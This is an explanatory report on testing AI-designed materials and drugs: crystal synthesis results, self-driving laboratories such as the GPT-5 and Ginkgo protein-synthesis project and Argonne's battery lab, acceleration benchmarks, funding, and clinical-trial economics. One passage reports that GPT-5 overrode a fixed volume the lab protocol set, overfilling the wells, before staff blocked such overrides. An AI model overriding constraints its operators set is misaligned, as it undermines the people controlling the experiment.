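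Automated analysis has since become more cautious. *Dara* (2025) presents software that tests several explanations of the same pattern instead of looking for one good fit. Di Gianluca and colleagues added a disordered version of every ordered crystal to their automated search, then compared the rival explanations for each sample. Three of their 34 samples still fitted the ordered and disordered versions equally well. In two of those, the uncertainty was about how the iron and cobalt were arranged, and any peaks from an ordered arrangement would have been at most 0.04% as high as the strongest peak.

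### Newer predictions

MatterGen, a generative model newer than GNoME and published in 2025, can design crystals with a property the user asks for. When researchers made one of its proposals, TaCr₂O₆, the result was a disordered form that chemists had first made in 1971, according to Di Gianluca and colleagues. They also describe a study in which Prein and colleagues made seven of 16 compounds from a database, six of which were already in the literature.

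Di Gianluca and colleagues' own experiment, from November 2026, is a stricter test. They chose 34 compounds on or near the hull in three large databases and made them by arc melting, which uses an electric arc to melt the ingredients together. The method is cheap and quick. The team melted each sample three to five times for 15 to 30 seconds, though they also kept some at 1,000 °C for a week to let the atoms settle.

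Only eight of the 34 formed an ordered crystal that matched a predicted structure, and in two of those the matching structure wasn't the one with the lowest predicted energy. Ten formed a disordered relative of the predicted crystal, and 11 separated into several other compounds. One formed a different kind of disordered crystal, and the team couldn't identify what the last four formed.

Three of the eight were already known. The team had screened out known compounds before starting, but mainly by using database labels, which were incomplete. The Materials Project, for instance, marked YSnCu as theoretical even though it was in the ICSD. By the strictest standard, only GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si were new compounds. The laboratory therefore made about four attempts for each predicted crystal that formed, and about 11 for each new compound.

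A better filter might improve those numbers. Di Gianluca and colleagues looked at three properties that chemists can estimate before making anything:

- The compound lies below the hull in one of the databases.
- A model trained on known compounds gives it less than a 20% chance of being disordered.
- Its atoms would return to their places after a small disturbance, instead of shifting into another arrangement.

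Eleven of the 34 compounds met all three conditions. Eight of those formed, and none of the other 23 did. These results probably overstate how well the conditions predict whether a compound will form. The team assessed the combination on the same 34 results it was drawn from, so it needs to be tested on new compounds.

As with designed proteins, success rates depend heavily on which targets a laboratory chooses. Gautier and colleagues made 15 of 16 predicted compounds from one well-understood chemical family. Their purest products were at least 130 meV per atom below the hull they had calculated, about five times the typical margin for the eight compounds that formed in Di Gianluca and colleagues' experiment. Narayan and colleagues tried to make 15 predicted compounds containing sulfur or selenium and made none.

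### Stable, makeable, new and useful

Announcements of AI-designed materials can easily conflate four claims that need different tests. A DFT calculation gives evidence that a crystal is stable. Showing that someone can make it requires synthesizing it and reliably identifying the product. Showing that it is new requires searching the literature, including for disordered versions under other formulas. Showing that it is useful requires measuring the property somebody wants, and then assessing the material's cost and how it behaves in a device.

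A material can pass some of these tests and fail others. CaFe₂P₂O₉ was predicted to be stable, and the A-Lab made it, but it wasn't new. YCoSi formed in a structure 32 meV per atom higher in energy than the predicted one, so a laboratory can make a structure that isn't the most stable one. ZrPt₅Si was predicted to be stable, formed as predicted and seems to be new, but five of every seven atoms in it are platinum, so it would need a valuable property to justify its price.

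Usefulness can take the longest to establish. Bisht and colleagues give the example of solid electrolytes, which could replace the liquid ones in batteries. An AI system can search for crystals that conduct lithium ions well, but a battery maker also needs one that stays stable against the electrodes and can be made in bulk. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* reports that Cheetham and Seshadri examined GNoME's predictions and found little evidence that its candidates were new, credible and useful all at once.

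## Self-driving laboratories: what they speed up and what they cannot

The A-Lab is a self-driving laboratory, in which software chooses an experiment, robots run it, and the software uses the result to choose the next one. Such laboratories are the most direct attempt to make testing keep up with the candidates that AI systems propose. They can reduce the number of tests a project needs and the work each test requires. The time saved depends largely on how long the test itself takes.

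### The closed loop

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected the language model GPT-5 to Ginkgo's robotic laboratory in Boston for a six-month project. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes how they used the system to look for a cheaper way to do cell-free protein synthesis. This technique makes proteins in a mixture of cell contents and other ingredients instead of in living cells. Their test protein glows green, so a brighter mixture has made more of it.

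Each round went through six steps:

1. Choose: GPT-5 designs mixtures for plastic plates with 384 small wells. Each plate holds 78 mixtures, with four copies of each, plus wells for comparison.
2. Prepare: Machines dispense the ingredients, one of them by using sound to move tiny droplets. A finished reaction is only 20 microlitres, less than half a drop of water.
3. Run: An incubator keeps the plate at 30 °C, usually for 20 hours.
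4. Measure: A plate reader records how brightly each well glows.
5. Interpret: Software converts brightness into grams of protein per litre, using wells that contain known amounts.
6. Update: GPT-5 receives the results, writes notes on what they might mean and designs the next plates.

Ginkgo puts each instrument on its own cart with a robotic arm, and a track carries plates between carts. Staff can connect different carts for different kinds of experiment.

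People still did much of the work around the loop. They chose the goal, wrote the robots' protocols, made the cell extract, loaded ingredients and plates, and bought new ingredients that GPT-5 suggested. In the first round, GPT-5's notes recorded that copies of the same mixture often gave very different results, with variation above 40%, so Ginkgo's staff tested the stock solutions by hand and changed several that were hard to dispense accurately or tended to form solids. The typical variation within a plate then fell to 17%.

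Before the robots ran a design, a program checked that the laboratory could carry it out. Some designs failed this check, so the team had GPT-5 produce twice as many as it needed. A computer can run this small output gate almost instantly, checking whether the volumes are allowed and the ingredients are in stock, but it can't check whether a mixture will make protein.

Two of the 480 plates that passed and ran in the six rounds had serious design errors. In one, GPT-5 had overridden a fixed volume to make room for other ingredients, and the wells received too much liquid. The team changed the program to block such overrides. In the other, a unit conversion error left every well with only glucose and ribose, which can't make protein.

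### Fewer tests and faster tests

Good software can reach a target with fewer tests, which reduces the cost of a project in almost any field. Robots can run more tests per day, but this saves time only if most of each test is spent on handling rather than waiting.

Suppose a chemist testing evenly spaced recipes would need 600 tests to find a good enough battery electrolyte, and an algorithm would need only 100. At $200 a test, the algorithm saves $100,000. But if each test takes three days and the algorithm needs each result before choosing the next recipe, its 100 tests take 300 days.

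The 600 tests could finish much sooner, because the chemist knows all the recipes in advance. A laboratory with room for 100 tests at a time would need six batches, or 18 days. The algorithm could also work in batches, but some of its choices would be less informed. The last row of the table assumes that this raises its total to 150 tests.

| Method | Tests | Duration | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced recipes, 100 at a time | 600 | 18 days | $120,000 |
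| Algorithm, one at a time | 100 | 300 days | $20,000 |
| Algorithm, ten at a time | 150 | 45 days | $30,000 |

Robots would shorten the 300-day campaign only by reducing handling time. If each test takes one day of handling and two days of reaction, cutting the handling to an hour brings the total to 204 days. By Amdahl's law, even instant handling couldn't bring it below 200.

*Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (Hur and Lee, 2026) proposes an AI agent that would reduce both the number of rounds and the cost of each. To reduce the number of rounds, a language model would suggest promising conditions based on the scientific literature and past results, and Bayesian optimisation would help choose among them. To make each round cheaper, another model would predict an expensive measurement from cheap ones, and the laboratory would make the expensive measurement only when the prediction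 was uncertain.

Hur and Lee's main example is metal printing. A quick hardness test can often replace pulling a sample apart to measure its strength, but it can miss hidden pores that cause the metal to break. The size of any saving is unknown because Hur and Lee are still building the laboratory. They plan to compare the agent's choices of experiment with human choices, random search and ordinary Bayesian optimisation.

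Hur and Lee also give a reason not to rely on a language model alone to run the loop. In an earlier study, Gupta and colleagues shuffled the results they gave to AI agents, so the outcomes no longer matched the experiments. The agents often chose the same next experiments anyway. Hur and Lee would therefore pass every result through a statistical model, which lets them measure how much the results affect the next choice.

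### How many tests the algorithms save

Published estimates of how much self-driving laboratories accelerate research range from twofold to a thousandfold, according to Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking self-driving labs*. They reviewed 42 studies containing 63 comparisons, and focused on two measures:

acceleration factor = tests the reference method needs to reach a target / tests the algorithm needs to reach it

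enhancement factor = algorithm's best result after *n* tests / reference method's best result after *n* tests

Suppose that after 50 tests an algorithm has found a reaction with an 84% yield, while random search has found one with 70%. The enhancement factor is 84/70, or 1.2. If random search needs 300 tests to reach 84%, the acceleration factor is 300/50, or 6. Neither measure includes the speed of the robots.

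Adesiji and colleagues list 33 acceleration factors in a table, grouped by reference method. The factors range from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6.

| Reference method | Number of figures | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19 | 5 | 2 to 100 |
| Evenly spread choices | 6 | 35 | 2.5 to 61 |
| Another algorithm | 6 | 6.5 | 1.4 to 20 |
| People | 2 | 1.3 | Both 1.3 |

The groups are small and cover different problems, so they don't show that spreading tests evenly is worse than choosing at random. For a working laboratory, the most important comparison is between an algorithm and its own scientists, and there is little evidence on that. Only two of the figures involve people, and one of those compares them with random choice rather than a learning algorithm. In the other, experts took 13 or 14 trials to find the best temperature for making a material, and Bayesian optimisation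 took ten.

That problem had only one setting to adjust. Shields and colleagues compared an algorithm with 50 expert chemists on a harder problem, with ten dimensions. Both tried to improve the yield of a reaction, using results that a laboratory had already collected. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, but by the fifteenth the algorithm was ahead on average. Within 50 experiments it had found the best conditions, which none of the chemists found. Acceleration factors also tended to be higher in searches with more settings, where random choice has more combinations to cover.

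One of the largest figures, the factor of 100, comes from a search for better palladium films, in which an algorithm matched the result of 10,000 random tests with 100 of its own. Both sets of tests took place in a computer model fitted to earlier experiments. Only seven of the 33 figures come from comparisons that Adesiji and colleagues class as experimental.

One of those seven, a factor of 37.5, is for a laboratory that makes light-emitting nanocrystals. Its team first ran 150 experiments spread across the possible conditions. An algorithm trained on their results then beat the best of them after four more rounds. The factor appears to be 150 divided by four, which doesn't count the training experiments toward the algorithm's total.

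The acceleration factor also depends on the target. In one search for tougher structures, it was 18 when the target was the best result from a grid of 600 designs and 56 when the target was the best result the algorithm found.

The enhancement factor is even harder to compare between projects, because the material limits how large it can be. If a typical random recipe yields 60% and the best possible one yields 90%, no algorithm can have an enhancement factor above 1.5 over the typical recipe. Most reported values were between 1 and 2. A few were much higher, up to 23, because those studies counted how many good recipes each method found instead of comparing the best ones.

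The factor is still useful for planning. It usually peaked after 10 to 20 experiments per setting, so an algorithm adjusting four settings would have its largest lead over random search after roughly 40 to 80 experiments. The lead then shrinks as random search finds good recipes too. Noisy measurements slow the algorithm's search for the best conditions, especially when a small change in the settings has a large effect.

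A median of 6 is therefore a reasonable guide to what an algorithm saves over an uninformed search, but it probably overstates the saving over a good chemist. It also leaves out the work of building the laboratory and deciding which settings to vary. Adesiji and colleagues examined 111 papers on self-driving laboratories, and only about 40% reported a comparison. Teams with disappointing results may have been less likely to publish one.

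### A cheaper recipe for making proteins

Smith and colleagues compared their recipes with the best one people had published. According to Nature, Meagan Olsen, a PhD student at Northwestern University, had tested 1,231 mixtures over four months and found one at least six times cheaper than existing recipes. Her mixture cost $698 per gram of protein.

Over six rounds, GPT-5 and the Ginkgo laboratory tested 29,527 mixtures. The best one made protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than Olsen's mixture, because each litre cost about 23% less and made 27% more protein.

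The laboratory tested about 16 times as many mixtures per month as Olsen had. It also used 24 times as many in total, so the campaign is evidence that the laboratory tests faster, but not that it needs fewer tests. Olsen's recipe was already cheap, and further improvements may have been harder to find. Smith and colleagues compared the result with her published figures instead of running a second campaign with another method, so their data can't be used to calculate an acceleration factor.

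Testing was very cheap by the standards of biology. At the final recipe's price, the ingredients for a 20-microlitre reaction cost less than three cents, and those for testing a mixture four times cost about ten cents. Plates, instruments and staff cost extra, and many earlier mixtures were more expensive. Even so, with a measurement like this one, a laboratory can try thousands of candidates, which it could not afford at the $119 or more that Naughton quotes for a protein-binding test.

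It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from GPT-5. Before the fourth round, the team gave it internet access, data-analysis tools, more detailed results and Olsen's paper. The team also improved the DNA and the cell extract at about the same time. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) emphasises that GPT-5 set the record within three rounds of getting the tools and the paper, but the experiment can't separate the effects of these additions from those of the better DNA and extract.

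People also set the amounts of cell extract and DNA, which make up more than 90% of the cost of Olsen's mixture. Ginkgo's standard protocol used less of both than she had, and most of the saving per litre came from this reduction. GPT-5 still had to design the rest of the mixture around those amounts and find ingredients that produced more protein with less extract and DNA. Some of its ideas were good. Before it saw Olsen's paper, it had suggested several of the cheap ingredients that her recipe relies on.

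In the first three rounds, Smith and colleagues also had another language model, acting as a senior scientist, score each proposed plate before they tested it. Some of the best mixtures came from plates with low scores, and costs kept falling in two later rounds without scoring. This evidence is weak because the rounds differed in other ways, but it doesn't support replacing the experiment with an AI reviewer.

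The small plates were themselves a proxy test. The $422 figure comes from reactions that people prepared by hand in larger tubes, which give the mixture more oxygen. The winning recipe made 3.04 grams of protein per litre in the tubes but only 0.29 in the 384-well plates. It was the cheapest of the six leading recipes in tubes but made the least protein of the six in the plates, so a laboratory that chose by plate yield alone would have picked another recipe.

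The recipes may also work less well for other proteins. When the team tried one recipe on 12 proteins besides the green one, a standard gel test detected six and a second method detected nine. OpenAI acknowledges that the results cover one protein and one cell-free system.

### Battery chemistry that resisted automation

A team at Argonne National Laboratory had a much harder time automating its tests. *Navigating the path to autonomy* (Robertson, Shkrob and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team built a self-driving laboratory for flow batteries, which store energy in liquids. The team wanted solvents in which the charged molecules would last as long as possible.

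The problem was difficult for two reasons. Air destroys many of the charged molecules, so the samples had to stay sealed for days or weeks. A good solvent also takes longer to test than a bad one, because the molecules in it decay more slowly. The team tried four ways of measuring the decay.

| Method | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Electron paramagnetic resonance, which detects unpaired electrons | Measures the charged molecules directly, in tubes that stay airtight for weeks | People fill the tubes by hand, and the instrument measures one at a time |
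| Nuclear magnetic resonance, which detects the products of decay | A robot can load up to 120 tubes | Standard caps let in air, and the signals overlap |
| Gas chromatography, which separates the products | Gives a clear signal for each product | The sampling needle lets in air, and each sample takes 15 minutes |
| Light absorption, since the charged molecules are coloured | Measures hundreds of wells on a plate | Some solvents dissolve the plates, and condensation distorts the readings |

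Studying 15 combinations with the first method took four months of instrument time. The second method looked more promising because the team's instrument came with a robotic arm. But the airtight tubes chemists normally use didn't suit the robot's gripper, so the team sealed ordinary tubes with silicone cones and melted wax. Each reading took three to five minutes, and samples that were changing quickly needed frequent readings, so the team found it hard to follow more than ten samples at once.

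For gas chromatography, the team put a nitrogen-filled canopy around the instrument, but air still leaked slowly into the samples. They then prepared fresh vials in stages, so that no vial had to last the whole experiment. This tracked the decay accurately but took 500 injections over 50 days. Robertson and colleagues call the approach expensive and wasteful.

All three methods would have been acceptable for an ordinary study. The team gave them up because none could supply data fast enough, or in a simple enough form, for software to choose the next experiment. Measuring colour reveals less about the chemistry, but a machine can do it for a whole plate.

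Biologists already use plate readers for this, mostly with water-based samples. In the Argonne tests, one solvent turned a polystyrene well black almost immediately, and a common battery solvent did the same within ten days. A different plastic held up better, but not against every solvent. The team used glass-coated plates for undiluted solvents, though these could be too expensive for a long campaign.

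Air also seeped through the film covering the plates, so the team moved the plate reader into a glovebox, a sealed cabinet filled with nitrogen. Condensation then formed on the film and bent the light. Shaking the plates helped, but the team solved the problem mainly with a new way of processing the data. Once, a slight misalignment caused the pipetting robot to lift an entire plate.

Once the laboratory worked, its two plate readers could handle 768 samples a week, and the team screened hundreds of solvents. Supplies then became the limit. The team had to buy more than half of the study's about 150 chemicals, often from small sellers. People also had to remove the dissolved air from each chemical by hand.

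The algorithm's acceleration factor over a well-designed random search was only 2 to 3, below the median in the earlier review. Robertson and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of predicting one solvent's results from another's, since changing one atom in a molecule can change its behaviour completely. The factor fell further as they used up the available chemicals. They stopped while they were still finding promising solvents, because each new one took too much work.

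They conclude that "the digital component is often the easiest part". This is one team's account of an unusually awkward kind of chemistry, and some of its solutions should help the next laboratory that works with air-sensitive liquids. But an acceleration factor covers only the time after the campaign starts, so it leaves out the months spent finding a suitable measurement.

### Waiting, supplies and repairs

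Even a well-built laboratory has to wait for its reactions, but this took up little of Ginkgo's six-month project. Six 20-hour incubations add up to five days. Most of the remaining time was spent running hundreds of plates, preparing materials and improving the process, and more equipment and staff could have shortened much of that work.

The Argonne team faced longer waits, because directly measuring whether a solvent keeps molecules stable for weeks takes weeks. Chemists can sometimes speed up a reaction with harsher conditions and use the result to predict what happens at normal speed. But this test is a proxy, and its prediction may be wrong if the molecules decay differently under those conditions.

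Robots also use up supplies quickly. Smith and colleagues write that ingredients and consumables, not staff, account for most of the cost of experiments in automated laboratories. Robertson and colleagues warn that more automation can raise labour costs by creating more low-skilled work, such as refilling supplies, cleaning labware and disposing of waste. They probably differ because Ginkgo's robots mixed the same set of ingredients thousands of times, so staff could prepare large batches, whereas each new solvent at Argonne needed its own preparation. A search through very different candidates is likely to resemble the Argonne case.

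Shared instruments create queues, which can affect the results as well as the schedule. When Ginkgo's laboratory was busy, some plates stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours instead of 20. Others went into a different machine that shook them for six hours. From the fourth round, the team gave GPT-5 the actual incubation times so that it could account for the differences. At Argonne, the more powerful of two magnetic resonance instruments was available for long runs only at weekends.

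Self-driving laboratories still need people when something goes wrong. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, reports that a jammed rack, a spill or an empty container can stop the A-Lab overnight. A graduate student then gets an alert and tries to fix the problem remotely, using the laboratory's cameras. Early on, the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could press its start button. Sisson puts the laboratory's current speed at roughly 100 times that of a human researcher, but this is the speed of running experiments, and a useful material won't necessarily reach the market 100 times sooner.

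According to Nautilus, many of these stoppages happen because most laboratory robots repeat a fixed sequence of movements, and a stuck cap or a misplaced tube can stop them. Medra, a company in the San Francisco Bay Area, is trying to build robots that adapt to such problems. If it succeeds, laboratories could automate more kinds of sample preparation and need fewer repairs at night.

Some research is poorly suited to a closed loop even when the robots work. Nature reports doubts about tasks that need dexterity and about experiments without a clear measure of progress. The protein project had a single number to improve, the cost per gram. Penadés's group was trying to find out how a piece of DNA gets into cells, and there was no score that software could use to measure progress. Robots could still run the individual experiments in such a project, but somebody would have to decide what each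 result meant and which explanation to test next.

### Who pays and who gets access

A self-driving laboratory costs far more than most research groups can afford, so governments have started to pay for shared ones. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation offered up to $100 million for a network of "programmable cloud laboratories", which scientists could use over the internet. The programme has since grown to $380 million, awarded to 20 teams over four years, and the Astera Institute, a philanthropic organisation, is adding about $20 million.

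That comes to an average of $19 million in NSF money per team, or a little under $5 million a year. The laboratories will cover fields including biology, chemistry, metals and electronics. University and company researchers will be able to send them experiments without buying their own robots. Astera's money is meant to encourage the teams to publish their data quickly and in a form that other researchers and AI systems can reuse. The data could include the failed tests that journals rarely print.

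A remote user can run only the experiments that a laboratory has the instruments and protocols for, and someone still has to supply unusual materials. The Argonne team's solvents, for example, would have needed a laboratory with gloveboxes and suitable plates.

NSF counts its network as part of the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI that President Trump launched in November 2025. Washenko (2026) reports in *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* that several federal agencies are contributing. The awards announced in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) brought the number of first-year projects to 297 and included 12 larger awards worth $159 million in total.

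Only part of the $5 billion pays for robotic laboratories. The 12 larger awards include a simulation of a fusion device, software for designing microchips and calculations in particle physics. One will pay for a fivefold expansion of a database of RNA structures, and another for an AI system to run particle accelerators. These projects may produce better predictions or make better use of existing machines, but most won't add much capacity for testing new candidates.

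British plans are at an earlier stage. The UK government made automated laboratories one of the priorities in its AI for Science strategy. In November 2025 its Sovereign AI Unit asked teams that build them for ideas, a request that the UK government's *Sovereign AI Open Call* (2025) describes as early market research. The unit said future support might include investment or funding. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) has since announced another £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British AI companies in general.

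ARIA is funding smaller projects through its *AI Scientists* programme, which supports systems that could plan experiments, run them in automated laboratories and interpret the results. The programme offered each team up to £500,000 for at most nine months, according to C2D3's *AI Scientists Funding Call*. That is enough to try out a system in an existing laboratory but much less than the average NSF award.

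Companies are spending on a similar scale to governments. *Self-driving labs = infrastructure, not just intelligence*, by the venture capital firm IQ Capital, reports that Periodic Labs raised $300 million and Lila Sciences $235 million, together more than NSF is giving to all 20 of its teams. Google DeepMind (2025) announced plans to open its first automated laboratory in Britain in 2026 to work on new materials. Private laboratories can decide who uses their equipment and keep their failed experiments secret.

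The UK government's strategy also aims for researchers to be able, by 2030, to develop trial-ready drugs within 100 days, according to techUK, a trade association. Meeting that target would get candidates into human trials much sooner, so the trials would take up an even larger share of the time before patients could benefit.

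## Clinical trials as the check on a drug candidate

By law, a company can't sell a new medicine until a regulator such as the FDA approves it. Regulators rely mainly on clinical trials, in which researchers give the drug to people and record what happens. Kazimi (2026) writes in *Evolving Drug Discovery* that discovery typically takes the first four years of a decade or more of research, while late-stage trials account for most of the time and cost. Kazimi runs Nimbus Therapeutics, a company that designs drugs with computational tools.

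### The three phases

Phase I examines whether people can tolerate the drug, how their bodies absorb and clear it, and what dose to use. Phase II is the first serious test of whether it helps patients with the disease. Phase III compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger group, to confirm the benefit before a regulator decides whether to approve it.

| Phase | People | Typical length | Average cost of a study | Share of drugs that pass |
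|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 20 to 80 | Months | $4 million | 40 to 65% |
| II | Up to several hundred | Months to two years | $13 million | About 40% |
| III | Hundreds to thousands | One to four years | $20 million, often far more | About 25 to 50%, including approval |

The number of people in Phase I comes from *Revolutionizing clinical trials*, the costs from Santoro (2026), and the historical Phase I pass rate from *Redefining drug discovery*. The last pass rate is inferred from Santoro's estimate that, historically, 5 to 10% of drugs entering trials reach the market. If half of drugs pass Phase I and 40% of those pass Phase II, a fifth reach Phase III, so 25 to 50% of those must succeed there and win approval.

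Companies also spend time between phases analysing results and preparing the next trial. Roland (2026) reports in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* that longer trials and longer gaps between them notably slowed drug development in 2025, and that slow enrolment was a major contributor. For cancer drugs, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an average of 10.8 years for the three phases, with less than a 5% chance of passing all of them.

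### Why trials need so many patients

A trial has to detect a drug's effect despite differences among patients that exist with or without the drug. Statisticians therefore measure the effect in standard deviations and call the result *d*. If patients' blood pressure has a standard deviation of 10 points and a drug lowers the average by 5 points, *d* is 0.5.

Suppose a trial gives the drug to *n* patients and a placebo to another *n*. Because of chance differences between the groups, the gap between their averages has a random error of √(2/*n*) standard deviations. To keep false positives to 5%, researchers usually count a gap as real only if it is at least 1.96 times that error. For a drug to clear this bar in 80% of trials, its true effect has to be a further 0.84 times the error above the bar. The effect must therefore equal 2.8 × √(2/*n*), which rearranges to:

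patients per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 16 / *d*²

| Effect (*d*) | Patients per group | Patients in a two-group trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 16 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 64 | 128 |
| 0.25 | 256 | 512 |
| 0.1 | 1,600 | 3,200 |

Halving the effect quadruples the number of patients. A company also has to recruit extra people to replace those who drop out.

The 80% is the trial's sensitivity. Half of the 5% consists of trials in which a useless drug looks harmful, so useless drugs look helpful 2.5% of the time. If 30% of the drugs entering Phase III work, about 93% of those that pass will work. A pass is therefore far more reliable than one from the assays described earlier, partly because the earlier phases have already raised the base rate. The trial still rejects a fifth of the good drugs, and it provides little evidence about harms too rare to appear among a few hundred patients.

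The price per patient has also climbed. The Century of Biology's *AI Versus Eroom's Law* reports that George Yancopoulos, who co-founded the drug company Regeneron in 1988, said a trial cost $10,000 per patient then and can cost as much as $500,000 now. At those prices, the 512-patient trial in the table would have cost about $5 million then and could cost as much as $256 million now.

### What an approved drug costs

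Published estimates of the cost of bringing one drug to approval run from $161 million to $4.54 billion. The Century of Biology, a newsletter by a biotech investor, explains that the estimates differ mainly in what they include. Some include only the money spent on the drug that succeeded. Others add the cost of the drugs that failed, and many also add the cost of capital, which is what investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited.

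As a simplified example, suppose laboratory and animal work costs $12 million per drug, Phase I $4 million, Phase II $13 million and Phase III $90 million. The laboratory and animal figure and the Phase III figure are close to those in a 2024 report for the US health department. Suppose also that 50% of drugs pass Phase I, 40% pass Phase II and 50% pass Phase III.

- The successful drug alone costs $119 million.
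- For each success, the company has to start ten drugs, take five into Phase II and two into Phase III. The total is $405 million.
- If the company spends that money seven years before approval on average, and investors expect 10% a year, the cost rises to about $790 million.

The most quoted estimate of the cost of developing a new drug, which Tomašev and colleagues also use, is $2.6 billion. It comes from a 2016 study by DiMasi and colleagues, who used confidential data from ten companies and included the cost of failed drugs and the cost of capital. Capital accounts for almost half of the total. Wouters and colleagues (2020) also included both, but they used public financial reports on 63 drugs, mostly from smaller companies, and found a median of about $1 billion.

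In the 2024 health department report, work before human trials accounts for 7% of out-of-pocket spending and the three phases account for 68%. Early research takes a larger share once failures are counted, because a company pays for it on every drug it starts, including the ones that fail. In the simplified example, it accounts for $120 million of the $405 million, or 30%. The Century of Biology gives a similar share for small biotech companies, which often sell a drug after Phase II. Up to that point, early research is about 30% of their costs.

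### Eroom's law

The nine-year doubling in the cost of an approved drug, mentioned earlier, began around 1950 and added up to a roughly hundredfold rise by 2010. Jack Scannell, who also studied proxy tests, named the pattern Eroom's law in 2012. "Eroom" is "Moore" backwards, after Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. He and his co-authors proposed four causes, which Lubroth summarises:

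- "Better than the Beatles": a new drug has to improve on all the old ones, many of which are now cheap generics.
- The cautious regulator: each drug scandal tightens the rules, and they rarely loosen again.
- Throwing money at it: companies answered problems by adding staff and budget, because returns had been good.
- The brute-force bias: researchers overestimated how much molecular biology and mass screening would raise a drug's chances in patients.

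The sample-size formula shows how strong the first cause can be. Suppose an old drug has an effect of 0.5 over placebo and a new one has an effect of 0.6. A trial of the new drug against placebo would need about 44 patients per group. A trial to show that it beats the old drug would need 1,600 per group, because the difference to detect is only 0.1. A better design tool doesn't help much here unless the new drug is much better than the old one.

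Scannell still thinks the four causes broadly explain the period up to 2010. He would rename the second, though, because regulators' caution probably reflects what society wants. He also thinks companies have become somewhat less inclined to try to solve problems by spending more money.

The Century of Biology describes the trend as continuing, but Scannell thinks it levelled off around 2010. Investors' returns, by contrast, stayed high from the 1960s until about 2000, then fell, and in recent years were probably below the cost of capital. The new weight-loss drugs may have raised them slightly.

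He doesn't dispute that AI tools are useful, but he asks why they should improve the industry's overall output when DNA sequencing, protein crystallography and genetically modified animals, all huge advances, did not.

### How AI-discovered drugs have fared

In a Boston Consulting Group analysis, Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) examined the pipelines of more than 100 companies built around AI and found 75 drugs that had entered human trials since 2015. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports that 21 of the 24 with Phase I results succeeded, as did four of the ten with Phase II results.

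The 88% in Phase I is well above the historical range, while the 40% in Phase II is typical. But with so few drugs, chance could have changed either figure substantially. The 95% confidence intervals are about 68% to 97% for Phase I and about 12% to 74% for Phase II. The Phase II result is therefore compatible with AI having made drugs much worse, much better or no different.

Roland's more recent figures from IQVIA, a company that runs trials and sells health data, show the same pattern. At small companies, 75% of programmes that used AI passed Phase I in the latest three-year window, substantially more than comparable programmes without it. In Phase II the two groups did about equally well. IQVIA checked that each programme had used AI, which kept the sample small. Too few programmes had finished Phase III to analyse.

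Roland points out that AI-generated drugs don't fail more often in Phase II, as they would if AI were merely getting weak drugs through Phase I. The higher Phase I pass rate therefore means that a larger share of drugs reaches Phase III. If 75% of drugs pass Phase I instead of 50%, and 40% still pass Phase II, then 30% reach Phase III instead of 20%.

### Molecules and targets

A common explanation is that the two phases test different things. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* describes Phase I as mainly a test of the molecule, including its safety and how it moves through the body. AI can learn a lot about this from existing chemical data. Phase II tests the choice of target. A molecule can block its target protein perfectly and still do nothing for the patient if the protein doesn't drive the disease.

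Several setbacks fit this account. Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025) describes a drug from Recursion, one of the best-known AI drug companies, that was safe in a mid-stage trial but showed little sign of working. *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that Exscientia, another well-known AI drug company, stopped work on a cancer drug after a competitor's results suggested that similar drugs had limited effect. Improving Exscientia's molecule would not have helped if the target was wrong.

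But AI may deserve less credit for the Phase I results than this explanation suggests. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an objection from Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes work on well-understood targets with familiar chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway. IQVIA compared companies of similar size, which doesn't address this objection. Roland says that most of the AI programmes in the analysis designed a molecule, typically for a known target. A fairer test would compare AI-designed and conventional drugs aimed at the same proteins.

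Pass rates also reflect business decisions as well as scientific results. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* reports that the developers of DSP-1181, an AI-designed drug, dropped it despite its good safety record in Phase I. Whether that counts as a failure depends on how failure is defined, and one or two such cases can shift a rate based on 24 drugs.

The simplified cost example shows roughly what improvements at each stage are worth. Each pass rate below rises by half, while everything else stays the same.

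| Change | Spending per approved drug | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| None | $405 million | – |
| Phase I pass rate rises from 50% to 75% | $352 million | 13% |
| Phase II pass rate rises from 40% to 60% | $330 million | 19% |
| Phase III pass rate rises from 50% to 75% | $270 million | 33% |
| Laboratory and animal work becomes free | $285 million | 30% |

Santoro argues that the largest gain would come from predicting whether drugs will work, because most of the industry's spending goes to late failures. The table supports him on Phase III, but it also shows that he understates the importance of savings on early work. He cites a Boston Consulting Group estimate that AI roughly doubles a drug's odds of getting from Phase I to the market, to between 9 and 18%. That estimate assumes that AI-designed drugs will pass Phase III as often as other drugs do, and nobody yet knows whether they will.

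Primack and Rychlewski (2026) report in *AI is not yet driving drug development* that a paper in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* called AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited" and blamed this mainly on the quality of the data on cells. Investors have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade, but trials take so long that even excellent drugs from the past few years would mostly still be in testing.

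### Rentosertib

Rentosertib, a drug from Insilico Medicine, may be the best evidence that AI can find a working target. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue builds up in the lungs for no known reason. Insilico used AI both to pick the target, a protein called TNIK that helps drive scarring, and to design the molecule that blocks it.

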